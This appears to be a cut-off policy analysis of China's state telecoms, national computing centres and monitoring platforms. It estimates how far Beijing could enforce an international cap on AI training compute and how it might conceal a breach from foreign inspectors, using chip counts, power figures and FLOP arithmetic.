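# China's state telecoms and national computing centres: policing AI training at home and hiding it from foreign inspectors

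## State-run computing in China and the two questions it raises

The Chinese state owns part of the country's computing capacity for artificial intelligence. Three telecom companies under the central government (China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom) run data centres and rent out AI chips. National supercomputing centres operate large scientific machines for universities, companies and government bodies. Since 2022 a government programme called East Data West Computing has steered new state-owned and private data centres towards eight hub regions, most of them in the west. If China agreed with other countries to limit the training of AI models, Beijing could use these institutions to enforce the limit on Chinese developers, and could also use them to break it in places that foreign inspectors would struggle to check.

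No government has announced an agreement to cap AI training. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, though Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails, according to ChinaTechNews's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither commitment caps training, so any claim about how China would enforce a cap, or cheat on one, is an inference from how its institutions work now and how they have behaved in other fields.

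### What a training limit would count

An AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's H100 is the usual standard of comparison. To train a model, a developer repeatedly passes data through a network and adjusts its weights, the numbers inside it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes hundreds or thousands of chips doing this together for weeks or months. The chips constantly exchange results, so they need fast links. A training run is one continuous use of many chips to produce a model, and a cluster is a group of AI chips linked closely enough to work on one training run.

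Compute, the computing capacity used to train or run models, is one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is the easiest of the three to govern because chips are physical objects, while anyone can copy a dataset, an algorithm or a finished model. A government can count chips, withhold them and spot the power-hungry buildings that house thousands of them, and only a few companies can make the best ones. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) presents limits on compute as a second-best alternative to limits on what models can do. Nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, but a developer can work out how much compute the training will use.

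The size of a training run, in floating-point operations (FLOP), is the product of four numbers:

total operations = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice; they lose the rest waiting for data and for one another. Ten thousand H100s, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, have a combined peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. At 35% utilisation they perform about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, so a 90-day run (7.776 million seconds) comes to about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

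Whether that run would break a training limit depends on which limit applies. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, compares eight proposals. Four would forbid training above a ceiling, which is 10²⁴ FLOP in one, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the other two. The remaining four concentrate on verification and don't specify a ceiling. With the chips and utilisation of the example above, the ceilings work out as follows.

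| Ceiling (FLOP) | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach it | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | about 3 days | about 370 |
| 10²⁵ | about 33 days | about 3,700 |
| 10²⁷ | about 9 years | about 370,000 |

The right-hand column matters most for concealment. To exceed the lowest ceiling, a government would have to hide fewer than fifty servers, at the usual eight chips each, while exceeding the highest in the same time would require hiding a cluster a thousand times larger.

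Negotiators might also have to lower their initial limit, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less compute. The draft treaty sets its limit at 10²⁴ because models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴, had used slightly more. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an argument that efficiency gains have already made the 10²⁵ threshold in the European Union's AI Act "structurally obsolete", and concludes that regulators would need to keep adjusting such thresholds and eventually add tests of what models can do. Each reduction would shrink the cluster that a violator had to hide.

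Peak speed also depends on precision, the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, a study of China's data-centre strategy, explains that 16-bit arithmetic is less exact but fast, which suits AI, while 64-bit arithmetic is very precise but slow, and is rarely used in AI. Chinese totals for "intelligent computing" usually assume 16-bit precision and are given in EFLOPS, each a billion billion operations per second. One EFLOPS at that precision is the peak speed of roughly 1,000 H100s. Analysts often convert such totals into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same compute. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates who owns the world's AI chips, converts at 8-bit precision where a chip supports it and at 16-bit otherwise. The same stock of Chinese chips can therefore yield different H100-equivalent figures, depending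 on the precision an analyst uses.

### The state telecoms

China Mobile has about a billion mobile customers, and its *Interim Report 2026* (2026) lists computing as one of its three principal businesses, alongside communications and AI. The company is listed in Hong Kong and Shanghai, and its state-owned parent, China Mobile Communications Group, holds 68.67% of the shares. China Telecom and China Unicom also have listed companies under state-owned parents. The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission, an agency of China's cabinet, oversees all three parents.

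Appointments show more about who controls the telecoms than shareholdings do. The Communist Party's personnel office, the Central Organization Department, manages roughly 3,000 senior officials, including leaders of state-owned enterprises, ministries, provinces and universities, according to Asia Society's *IBB Elite Politics* (2026). Officials move between these posts, including from one telecom to another. In October 2025 Chen Zhongyue, the chairman of China Unicom, became chairman and Party chief of China Mobile (Caixin Global, *China Mobile names China Unicom chief as new chairman*, 2025). His predecessor, Yang Jie, came from China Telecom, where he had also been chairman (Ning, *China Mobile Names China Unicom's ex-Chief as New Chairman*, 2025).

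Other executives move between the state telecoms and government. Dong Xin became chairman of China Unicom in February 2026. The company's notice of his election, *关于选举董事长的公告* (2026), shows that he had been chief executive of China Mobile and then deputy head of the state broadcasting regulator. An earlier Unicom chairman, Liu Liehong, left in July 2023 to run the new National Data Administration, according to Mobile World Live's *China Mobile CEO takes role at media watchdog*. That agency now coordinates East Data West Computing, so Liu oversees a programme that his old company and its rivals are helping to build.

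A telecom chairman whose next job depends on the Party probably has strong reason to follow an instruction from Beijing, whether to cut off a customer's training run or to keep quiet about one. But control over the chairman's career does not give the Party the same control over what each data-centre manager does day to day. The telecoms compete with one another for paying customers, and a branch office with a lucrative tenant might prefer not to ask what the tenant is training.

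### The national supercomputing centres

Hanso counts 14 national supercomputing centres in China in 2023, when the country had 633 large data centres and 60 "intelligent computing centres" built for AI. The supercomputing centres, in cities such as Tianjin, Guangzhou and Wuxi, developed around scientific simulation of weather, materials, and nuclear and fluid physics. This work often needs 64-bit arithmetic, so a centre's place in the world rankings of scientific computers is a poor guide to how fast it could train an AI model. Estimating that speed requires knowing which chips the centre holds and how fast they run at 16 bits. These centres matter for a training limit because they run large clusters for many users at once, so an AI training run could be one job among hundreds.

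### East Data West Computing

The government approved the programme in February 2022. Sun Wei, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's planning agency, gave the reason in an account published by China's State Council: most Chinese data centres stood in the east, where land and energy were running short, while the west had plenty of both, especially renewable energy. *China approves ten data center clusters* (Dunn, 2022) lists the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the energy administration as also approving the plan. Official accounts group the programme with earlier projects that carried water from south to north and gas and electricity from west to east. Under this one, users in the east send data west for storage and processing.

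The idea was about two years old by then. Hanso finds it in an NDRC plan of March 2020 and in a pilot in the western city of Lanzhou that September, while China Briefing's *Eastern Data, Western Computing* dates its introduction to the end of 2020. The final design has eight hubs, three in the east and five in the west, with ten data-centre clusters inside them. ("Cluster" here is the planners' word for a district of data centres, which may contain many clusters of chips.)

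| Hub | Part of China | Data-centre clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | East | Zhangjiakou |
| Yangtze River Delta | East | Yangtze River Delta, Wuhu |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao | East | Shaoguan |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | West | Tianfu, Chongqing |
| Inner Mongolia | West | Horinger |
| Guizhou | West | Gui'an |
| Gansu | West | Qingyang |
| Ningxia | West | Zhongwei |

Hanso describes the hubs as coordinating and distributing work across regions, while the data-centre clusters house the machines that do the work. Provincial officials lead the construction groups in several hubs, and the National Data Administration coordinates the whole system. A national monitoring platform has developed alongside the hubs. By August 2026 it was connected to about 70% of the country's intelligent computing, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network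 Construction* (2026).

Beijing decides where data centres in the hubs should go, but it owns only some of them. Many others have private owners or private tenants. The plan needs private money, as China Briefing points out, and in early 2025 the Wuhu data-centre cluster was running DeepSeek-R1, a private company's model. Epoch AI similarly warns that the China category in its compute estimates covers chips sold to companies based in the country and does not mean government ownership.

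### Domestic enforcement and foreign verification

State-run computing in China raises the questions of whether Beijing could make its own developers obey a limit on AI training, and whether foreigners could check that Beijing itself obeyed. Shavit calls the first domestic oversight and the second international oversight, and describes both with the same two roles. A "Verifier" wants to know whether a "Prover" has kept the rules, and the Prover has to demonstrate that it has. The Prover might gain from cheating but will cheat only if it can still appear compliant.

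In domestic enforcement, Beijing is the Verifier and a private developer such as DeepSeek is the Prover. In foreign verification, Beijing is the Prover and the Verifier is another government or an international inspectorate. A state telecom works for the Verifier in the first case and belongs to the Prover in the second.

Suppose China had accepted a training ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP, and a start-up rented 5,000 H100s from a state telecom for 90 days, enough to exceed the ceiling by about a third. The telecom would know who the customer was, how many chips it had rented and for how long, and how much electricity they used. If Beijing ordered the telecom to end the run, the order would go to managers whose careers the Party controls, and they could switch off the machines without entering anyone else's premises. Now suppose a ministry in Beijing had commissioned the run. The same managers would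 hold the same records and answer to the same superiors, who could tell them to log the job as weather simulation or leave the building off the list given to foreign inspectors.

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a foreign Verifier must confirm that a state's declared uses of compute were what the state says they were, and that there were no others, either in data centres the Verifier already knows about or in hidden ones. A declared site is a data centre that a government has reported to the other parties, and an undeclared site is one that it has not. The paper says any verification method should work "even against states determined to conceal non-compliance". A domestic regulator seldom has to meet that standard, because a company hiding a cluster from its own government must also hide it from the police, the tax office and the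 grid operator, while a state hiding one from foreigners can use the help of all three.

Success in domestic enforcement would therefore do little to help other governments verify China's compliance. Even if Beijing knew about every large training run in China, other governments would learn only what Beijing told them or what they could discover for themselves. A private developer might also exceed the limit without Beijing's knowledge, putting China in breach although its leaders had meant to comply. State ownership should make such accidental breaches rarer, since more of the chips would be held by companies that report to the government. It might also make a deliberate breach easier to conceal, because fewer people outside the chain of command would know of it.

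It is harder to say how much of this comes from state ownership itself. Beijing can also put heavy pressure on private companies, and if it could silence private data centre operators as easily as state ones, foreign inspectors would have little reason to care who owned the site.

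## Who owns, houses and connects China's AI chips

The AI compute that the three state telecoms report is at most about 13% of China's total, and other companies own part of it. If Beijing enforced a training limit only through chips the telecoms own, it would miss most of the country's AI chips.

A telecom can be involved in a training run by owning chips, housing them or connecting them. The owner of a chip decides who uses it. A telecom that houses a tenant's chips supplies the building, power and cooling, while the tenant runs its own machines. It can also connect data centres by carrying data between them on its fibre network. If ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, installed its own servers in a hall it rented from China Telecom, ByteDance would decide what to train. China Telecom would know how much electricity and bandwidth ByteDance used and could cut off either, but it would ordinarily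 have no access to the servers.

### The telecoms' own chips

China had 2,185 EFLOPS of intelligent computing at the end of June 2026, according to an industry ministry official cited in Xinhua's *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (2026). The telecoms' half-year results cover the same date, so their figures can be compared with this total.

| Company | Reported compute (EFLOPS) | What the figure covers | Share of national total |
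|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 112.7 | Chips it installed itself and chips it rents | 5.2% |
| China Telecom | 118.8 | Chips it owns and chips its platform can reach | 5.4% |
| China Unicom | 45 | Not specified | 2.1% |
| All three | 276.5 | | 12.7% |

The three companies count different things. China Mobile says in a footnote that its total combines self-built and rented capacity, but gives no breakdown. China Telecom's *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) gives two figures, several pages apart. The larger, 118.8 EFLOPS, is the "self-owned and accessed" compute on Xirang, a platform that sends customers' jobs to available chips. The smaller, 70.8 EFLOPS, is the company's own. The remaining 48 EFLOPS belongs to others. Xirang also helps customers manage their own machines, so a private company that connects its servers to the platform may be adding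 to China Telecom's larger figure while still owning all its chips. China Unicom's *2026 Interim Results Announcement* (2026) gives a scale of over 45 EFLOPS but doesn't define it.

Adding the three telecoms' figures together can count the same chips twice. If a private data-centre operator rented 5 EFLOPS of compute to China Mobile and also connected it to China Telecom's Xirang platform, both telecoms could report it, although the national total should include it only once. Using China Telecom's smaller figure lowers the combined share to 10.5%. If half of China Mobile's compute were rented (an arbitrary assumption), the three would own about 8%.

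The companies' totals may also use different precisions. China Mobile specifies 16-bit arithmetic, the usual basis for Chinese national totals, but the other two results announcements don't state a precision. Many AI chips run twice as fast at 8 bits, so a company that counted that way would look twice as large as it should in this comparison. The figures could also be too low, because they come from listed companies whose state-owned parents may hold some chips directly.

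The national total might be wrong too. The financial outlet Jinzhengyan's overview of the computing industry, *算力服务行业* (2026), gives ministry figures of 493 EFLOPS for the end of 2024 and 1,590 for the end of 2025. Some of that increase may come from counting more sites. The overview also gives 2,450 EFLOPS for the end of July 2026. Together with the ministry's quarterly totals, that figure implies growth of 265 EFLOPS in July and only 142 in August and September combined, which looks more like the result of two counting methods than a sudden slowdown in building. But the national total could be far too high without changing the conclusion about the telecoms. If their own figures are correct, they would hold at least half of China's AI compute only if the true total in June were about 553 EFLOPS or less, a quarter of the official figure.

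The telecoms are not clearly catching up either. China Telecom added 24.8 EFLOPS of its own in the first half of 2026, about 4% of the national increase, which raised its share from 2.9% to 3.2%. China Unicom had already reported 45 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, so its share fell from 2.8% to 2.1% over the same six months. By the end of September the national total had reached 2,592 EFLOPS, up 146% in a year (周 and 赵, 2026, *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*). In the three months to the end of September, China added more AI compute than the three telecoms had reported in total.

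The telecoms' share is small but still represents a lot of chips. At 16-bit precision, China Telecom's own 70.8 EFLOPS equals about 72,000 H100s, roughly 19 times what it would take to exceed a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. Exceeding 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time would take more compute than the three telecoms have between them, even on the generous count. Unless the ceiling is very high, the 13% share therefore limits the telecoms' usefulness for enforcement far more than for hiding a training run.

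The chips also have to be connected in large clusters. China Telecom reports four clusters of 10,000 chips each, and China Unicom says it has built centres of that size. If each chip ran at two-fifths of an H100's speed, one such cluster could pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about 12 weeks. China Mobile reports that over 90% of its in-service compute is in use, and China Telecom reports 94%. These percentages probably measure how much of the compute customers have taken up, rather than how close each chip comes to its peak speed. A ministry that wanted a cluster for a secret run would have to take compute from paying customers or wait for new machines, and either would leave traces in the telecom's accounts.

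### Buildings and electricity

The telecoms are much larger as data-centre landlords. China Telecom has nearly 8 GW of data-centre power capacity, including 16 campuses of roughly 100 MW each. China Mobile's contracted AI data centres exceed 7 GW, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026), though this may include buildings that are not yet running. China Unicom says it has over 1.15 million standard cabinets, with more than 74% in use. At 2.5 kW each, the cabinets total about 2.9 GW.

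Very little of China Telecom's 8 GW of capacity can be powering AI chips it owns. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a whole data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its AI chips, so each H100 needs about 1.4 kW. At that rate, China Telecom's own AI compute would need about 100 MW. Even if its chips used three times as much electricity for the same work, they would use less than 4% of the capacity. The rest runs ordinary cloud and telecom services or tenants' machines, or is unused.

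National statistics on server racks allow a rough estimate of the telecoms' share of the data-centre market. Jinzhengyan gives a national total of 13.73 million racks for 2025. China Unicom had over 1.10 million cabinets at the end of that year, or about 8%. If the ministry also counts a rack as 2.5 kW, national capacity is about 34 GW. That is plausible even though Chinese computing facilities used 170 billion kWh in 2025, an average of 19 GW, because the number of racks grew by half during the year and many were empty. China Telecom and China Unicom together would then have a little under a third of the capacity.

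That estimate is probably somewhat high, because it compares the telecoms' capacity in June 2026 with a national stock from six months earlier, and China Telecom's 8 GW may include power for cooling. But it also leaves out China Mobile. The three companies could easily house a third of the country's data-centre capacity, while they own at most an eighth of its AI compute. That capacity includes racks of web servers and disks, though, so the companies' share of the buildings that contain AI chips could be quite different.

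China Mobile's revenue is consistent with it acting as a landlord. In the first half of 2026 it earned 19.0 billion yuan from data centres and 5.3 billion from intelligent computing services, and its revenue from AI data centres grew to nearly six times the level of a year earlier. Over the same period, China Unicom put 37% of its capital spending, or about 8.9 billion yuan, into computing. It added around 50,000 cabinets, but its reported AI compute barely changed. It may have spent the money mainly on buildings and networks, although some could have gone on chips that had not yet arrived.

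Little public evidence shows which AI developers are among the tenants. In one known arrangement, Alibaba, a private e-commerce and cloud company, supplied Chinese-made AI chips for state-owned China Unicom's data centre in Xining in September 2025, according to Arizton's *China Data Center Market*. An outsider would need to see the contract to know whether China Unicom bought the chips or Alibaba kept ownership, and who could decide what ran on them.

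The telecoms also sell access to other companies' models. China Telecom offers 142 large models through its TokenHub service, and China Unicom's equivalent has more than 200. Developers may have trained these models elsewhere. Customers pay by the token, the small chunk of text that a language model reads or writes. Both companies have made selling tokens a priority, so much of their AI compute may be running finished models, though many of the same chips could be switched to training.

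### The links between data centres

All three telecoms are building fast networks between the East Data West Computing hubs. Xinhua reports more than 70 high-capacity routes around the hubs. China Unicom's network between hubs and nodes runs at 400 gigabits per second, and the company added more than 9,000 kilometres of backbone cable in 2025. China Mobile has cut the average delay between its computing sites to under 12 milliseconds.

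Each company also runs software that allocates computing work among sites. China Telecom's Xirang can handle more than 20 types of chip, and the company says it aims to make computing across the network visible and controllable. China Unicom has a similar platform called Xingluo, and China Mobile has one called the Computing Network Brain. A private owner that joins one of these platforms gives the telecom some knowledge of its machines, and perhaps some ability to schedule jobs on them. An owner that only leases a fibre line gives the telecom much less information and control.

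Connecting the chips gives a telecom less control over training than owning or housing them. Chips in a cluster exchange results within microseconds over cables inside the building, and that traffic doesn't have to cross a telecom's network. A developer needs the outside link mainly to bring in data and send out the finished model. Cutting the link would inconvenience the developer, but the training run could continue if the data had already arrived.

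Training across several sites would give the telecoms more leverage. China Unicom reports that it has done training and inference (running a finished model) across regions, on mixed types of chip, at production scale. A 12-millisecond delay between cities is thousands of times longer than the delay inside a cluster, so a developer who splits a run between them has to make the sites exchange results less often. If developers learn to do this efficiently, their runs will depend on the network operator. The same technique would let a state telecom spread a forbidden run over several sites that each look too small for it.

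### The other owners

At least 1,900 of the 2,185 EFLOPS belong to owners other than the state telecoms, including private technology companies, independent data-centre operators, local governments and state research bodies. Epoch AI does not separate these owners within its single category for China, which also leaves out smuggled chips.

Jinzhengyan lists Alibaba Cloud, China Telecom's cloud, China Mobile's cloud, Huawei Cloud and Tencent Cloud as the leading sellers of AI computing in China, in a market worth an estimated 130 billion yuan or more in 2025. If the list is in order of size, which the article does not specify, Alibaba sells more AI computing than China Telecom does. Alibaba also uses chips for its own models and shopping sites. It probably controls at least as much computing power as China Telecom's 70.8 EFLOPS, though it may lease some of it.

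Huawei, which designs AI chips and rents them out, had 17% of China's cloud infrastructure market in the last quarter of 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia carried by Business Wire. This is a poor guide to Huawei's share of AI compute, because cloud market figures include storage and ordinary servers and leave out chips that companies keep for themselves. If Huawei had 17% of all China's AI compute, it would have about 370 EFLOPS, more than the three telecoms combined. If only half of China's AI compute were for sale through clouds, 17% of that half would be less than 190 EFLOPS.

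The sales figures can miss a lot. ByteDance, for example, is not on the list of leading sellers, but Blackridge Research's *Top 5 Data Center Projects in China 2026* lists AI data centres it is building in Datong and Ulanqab, in northern China, as well as Alibaba sites operating in Hangzhou, Nantong, Heyuan and Ulanqab. For Tencent, the only evidence is its place among the leading clouds. The evidence is consistent with each of the biggest private companies holding somewhere between a hundred and a few hundred EFLOPS, but this is a guess, and too imprecise to rank them.

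Local governments and their investment companies hold an unknown amount of compute, which is the largest gap in the data on who owns China's AI chips. They paid for some of the country's intelligent computing centres, of which more than 500 were in use by June 2026 and nearly 400 more were planned or under construction. The state telecoms own a small minority of China's AI chips, but the state as a whole, counting every level of government, could own considerably more. A foreign inspector would count a city government's data centre as part of the state, but the centre doesn't answer to the agency that oversees the telecoms, and its managers may care more about the city's investment than about a national training limit.

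The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2025), in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告*, found that use of AI computing centres varied widely, with particular problems at those built by local governments and state investment platforms. The academy, a research institute under the industry ministry, says that pretraining a large general-purpose model takes a cluster of about 10,000 high-end chips with at least one EFLOPS of compute, but that centres of around 100 PFLOPS can run models, adapt existing ones or train small ones.

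That difference determines which centres matter under a training limit. At 35% utilisation, a centre with 100 PFLOPS would need about 11 months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the lowest proposed ceiling. A centre with one EFLOPS would reach that ceiling in about 33 days and 10²⁵ FLOP in about 11 months. If the ceiling were 10²⁵ FLOP or higher, many small municipal centres could therefore be too slow to matter, provided nobody linked them together. An idle centre with an EFLOPS or more would be harder to deal with, because its owner would have spare chips and be eager to use them.

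The chips have many owners but are concentrated in relatively few places. By July 2026, the eight hubs and three special zones that coordinate computing with electricity supply had over 85% of the country's compute. Although the programme is called "East Data, West Computing", eastern China still had 55.9% of the compute and the west had 32.6%.

### Where the leading developers train

Chip ownership figures do not show where the Chinese large language model developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu train their models. Epoch AI notes that most leading AI developers worldwide do not own the chips they use, and it counts rented compute as belonging to the cloud company that supplies it. A Chinese developer might train on its own chips in a rented data hall, on a private company's cloud, on a state telecom's cluster, or abroad. Similarly, the presence of DeepSeek-R1 in the Wuhu data-centre cluster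 does not show where DeepSeek trained the model.

Few owners have a cluster of 10,000 high-end chips, the figure the academy gives, but the state telecoms have at least several. If developers without their own clusters rent from the telecoms, the telecoms could be more important to training than their 13% share implies, but no public tenant list confirms that developers do.

Some Chinese training may take place outside China. Epoch AI expects most chips owned by Chinese companies to be in China, but notes that these companies can also rent cloud compute overseas. Chinese cloud companies also have sites abroad. Alibaba opened its fourth data centre in Japan in March 2026. If a Beijing start-up trained a model on rented chips in Japan, no Chinese state telecom could switch the machines off, and the chips would presumably be missing from China's national total. Beijing would have to put pressure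 on the start-up instead. Japan could inspect the building without China's permission. An agreement limiting training by Chinese developers would cover this run, unlike one limiting training on Chinese territory.

### What state firms may operate by 2030

The telecoms' share could grow. Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (9 June 2026) reported that government agencies, including the NDRC, were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a connected network of data centres. State firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the centres, according to one of Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Local suppliers, including Huawei, would provide at least 80% of technology such as AI chips, according to a Reuters summary of the report in The Standard, which also said the discussions were at an early stage.

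*China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026), by the consultancy Trivium China, traced the $295 billion figure to January 2025, when officials launching guidelines for national data infrastructure predicted total investment of around 2 trillion yuan over five years. Trivium also considered the sum small, at roughly $60 billion a year, compared with the $760 billion that the largest American cloud companies were on course to spend in 2026. Neither point contradicts the claim that state firms would run most of the new data centres. That claim is the one that matters for a training limit, and it rests on a single anonymous source.

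The telecoms can also run data centres that others pay for. Spread evenly over five years, 2 trillion yuan would be 400 billion a year. China Telecom and China Unicom together made 56.5 billion yuan of capital investments in the first half of 2026, including spending on their phone networks. Unless their budgets rise enormously, much of the money would have to come from elsewhere, such as private companies or local governments. The telecoms might then run data centres full of other owners' chips, which would expand their role as landlords while their share of chip ownership stayed about the same.

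In September 2026 the industry ministry published a five-year plan for the sector. It targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing by 2030 and projects 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure, a broader category than data centres. China Daily's account of the plan does not include state firms' share.

Reaching the target of 9,800 EFLOPS from September's 2,592 requires growth of about 37% a year, which is slower than in the previous year, when the total more than doubled. If China kept adding 407 EFLOPS every quarter, as it did between June and September, it would have about 9,500 by the end of 2030.

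To hold half of that 9,800, the state telecoms would have to acquire about 61% of everything China adds after June 2026. This calculation starts from their generous June figure of 276.5 and ignores chips that wear out. In the first half of 2026, China Telecom's own additions were about 4% of the national increase, and China Unicom's were close to zero.

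## How Beijing can monitor and stop training

To enforce a training limit at home, Beijing would have to notice a large training run, find out who was behind it and stop it. It is best equipped to stop a run, because officials can cut off electricity, network lines or new chips to almost any company in China. They are less certain to notice one, because the main national monitoring platform covers a shrinking share of the country's AI chips and, as officials describe it, measures capacity and load rather than individual jobs.

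### Noticing a large run

A training run big enough to break a compute limit needs many chips in one place, and few sites in China have enough. China had 42 clusters on the scale of 10,000 AI chips by May 2026, according to Global Times' *China's top industry regulator issues guidelines to chart AI and digital infrastructure* (2026). A cluster of that size could pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about 12 weeks, so a regulator enforcing that ceiling could start with a list of a few dozen sites. If the ceiling were 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth as many chips could reach it in the same time, and the list would grow to include many municipal centres and company server rooms.

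The platform Beijing might use to monitor AI training is still being tested. The National Data Administration is developing it to monitor computing resources across the country and help send work to them, and the test version is at Pengcheng Laboratory, a research institute in Shenzhen. It covers the ten data-centre clusters of East Data West Computing and some sites elsewhere, according to People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026). CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's international channel, reported official figures showing that 1.37 million of 1.88 million PFLOPS were connected at the end of March. By late August this had risen to 1.45 million, according to 第一财经's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026).

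| | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National total (EFLOPS) | 1,880 (end of March) | 2,185 (end of June) |
| Connected to the platform (EFLOPS) | 1,370 | 1,450 (late August) |
| Share connected | 73% | 66% |
| Not connected (EFLOPS) | 510 | 735 |
| Not connected, in H100s at 16-bit precision | about 516,000 | about 743,000 |

The summer column compares an August figure with a June total, so the share in August was probably lower than 66%. In September, the People's Daily app put the share at "over 60%" in *超六成算力纳入监测，一体化算力网如何建？* (2026). Science and Technology Daily's figure of about 70%, printed on 1 August, looks like the spring count. Builders are installing chips much faster than the platform is connecting them. China added 305 EFLOPS between March and June, while the platform added 80 between spring and late August.

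A 90-day training run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 3.7 EFLOPS, so the unconnected 735 EFLOPS would be enough for about 200 such runs at once if the chips were in suitable clusters, though many surely aren't. Some of the unconnected compute is inside the hubs. In March, the hubs held more than 80% of the national total, or at least 1,504 EFLOPS, which is 134 EFLOPS more than the platform had connected across the whole country.

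The industry ministry's national total includes the 735 EFLOPS that isn't connected to the platform, so somebody has reported those chips to the government, at least as a number in a table. Beijing could send officials to look at them. Chips missing from both the platform and the statistics, such as smuggled ones, are harder to police, and the coverage figures can't show how many of those there are.

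### Whether companies have to connect

Under published plans, governments encourage operators to connect. The ministry's 2025 plan for linking computing resources, *算力互联互通行动计划*, sets out a market-led approach that the government promotes. It calls for common rules on how operators join and leave the network, and includes no penalty for staying out. It applies only to "public" compute, which it doesn't define. The term probably means compute offered to outside customers, whoever owns it, because the leading computing companies are expected to connect theirs.

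On that reading, a company like ByteDance could train its own model on its own chips without having to connect them under the plan. Beijing could order the company to connect them, and very likely would if China had signed a training limit. But it would need a new rule and some time to install reporting software at every large site.

In September 2026 the ministry announced that a separate monitoring system, its China Computing Platform, had achieved coordinated monitoring of computing nationwide. According to Xinhua's *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (2026), ten provincial platforms had connected by August 2025, and the ministry then extended the system towards all 31 provincial-level regions. "Nationwide" therefore refers to the number of provinces covered. The article doesn't give the share of compute monitored, and a province can connect its platform while some of its data centres send that platform nothing,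 so the announcement doesn't show that the system closes the gap left by the one at Pengcheng. The article also reports that China's computing had suffered from unclear inventories and slow monitoring.

Different agencies oversee the two systems, and it isn't clear from the announcements whether they share data. If the ministry's system receives live data from most of the sites counted in its national total, Beijing's coverage could be much better than 66%. If it mostly collects figures that provinces compile from forms, it adds little to Beijing's ability to catch a training run. Economic Information Daily's *全国一体化算力监测落地 算力网建设提速* (2026) reports that China's cabinet called in September for stronger monitoring and scheduling of computing resources, so the cabinet evidently thinks the job is unfinished.

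### What the platforms record

Deng Qing, who works on the network at Pengcheng Laboratory, told People's Daily that monitoring provides real-time data on where computing resources are, their workload and how much is in use. This data doesn't identify the job being run, so a cluster training a forbidden model and one answering millions of chatbot questions could both appear as 10,000 heavily used chips.

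Local systems can go into more detail. The city of Xiamen published a technical specification in November 2025, *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档*, for the data that computing centres should send to its scheduling platform. They report:

- each AI chip's ID, brand, model, rated speed and server
- each customer's name, industry and national registration code
- how much compute each customer rents per day, split into Chinese and Nvidia chips
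- each customer's hourly use of processors, memory, storage and network bandwidth
- contracts, with dates, value and intended application.

There is no field for the job itself, such as the model a customer is training or the operations performed so far, but an official could still estimate the size of a run. For the start-up imagined earlier, which rents 5,000 H100s for 90 days, the centre would report a customer with 4,945 PFLOPS, busy around the clock. Multiplying that speed by 7.776 million seconds gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the most the chips could do in that time. At a more realistic 35% of peak, the total is 1.3 × 10²⁵. The hourly processor figure can't replace the 35% assumption, because such readings usually measure how much of the time a chip is busy, not how close it runs to its peak speed. On either estimate, the customer could be over a ceiling of 10²⁵, and an official would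 have good reason to ask what it was doing.

The hourly data would also help to distinguish training from other work. People's Daily quotes an engineer who describes demand from AI inference as "highly spiky". The invented sample data in Xiamen's specification show this pattern, with one customer's chip use climbing from 48% at five in the morning to 95% at ten. Training usually runs day and night at a steady rate. Steady use is only a clue, because a company can also keep its chips busy all night with inference jobs that nobody is waiting for, such as processing a backlog of documents.

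Xiamen has too little compute to test any of this on a large training run. It had 2,660 PFLOPS of public compute in April 2026, according to China Daily's *Xiamen's Siming Intelligent Computing Center joins national network* (2026). If that figure is for 16-bit precision, all the city's public chips together would need about four months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. This kind of reporting would matter much more in Horinger or Qingyang, where the big clusters are. Qingyang had more than 110,000 PFLOPS at the end of 2025, about 40 times Xiamen's total.

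The centres also supply the figures themselves. Xiamen's specification requires them to encrypt and sign each report, which stops outsiders from altering it on the way to the city but doesn't stop a centre from entering false numbers before it signs.

### Scheduling systems

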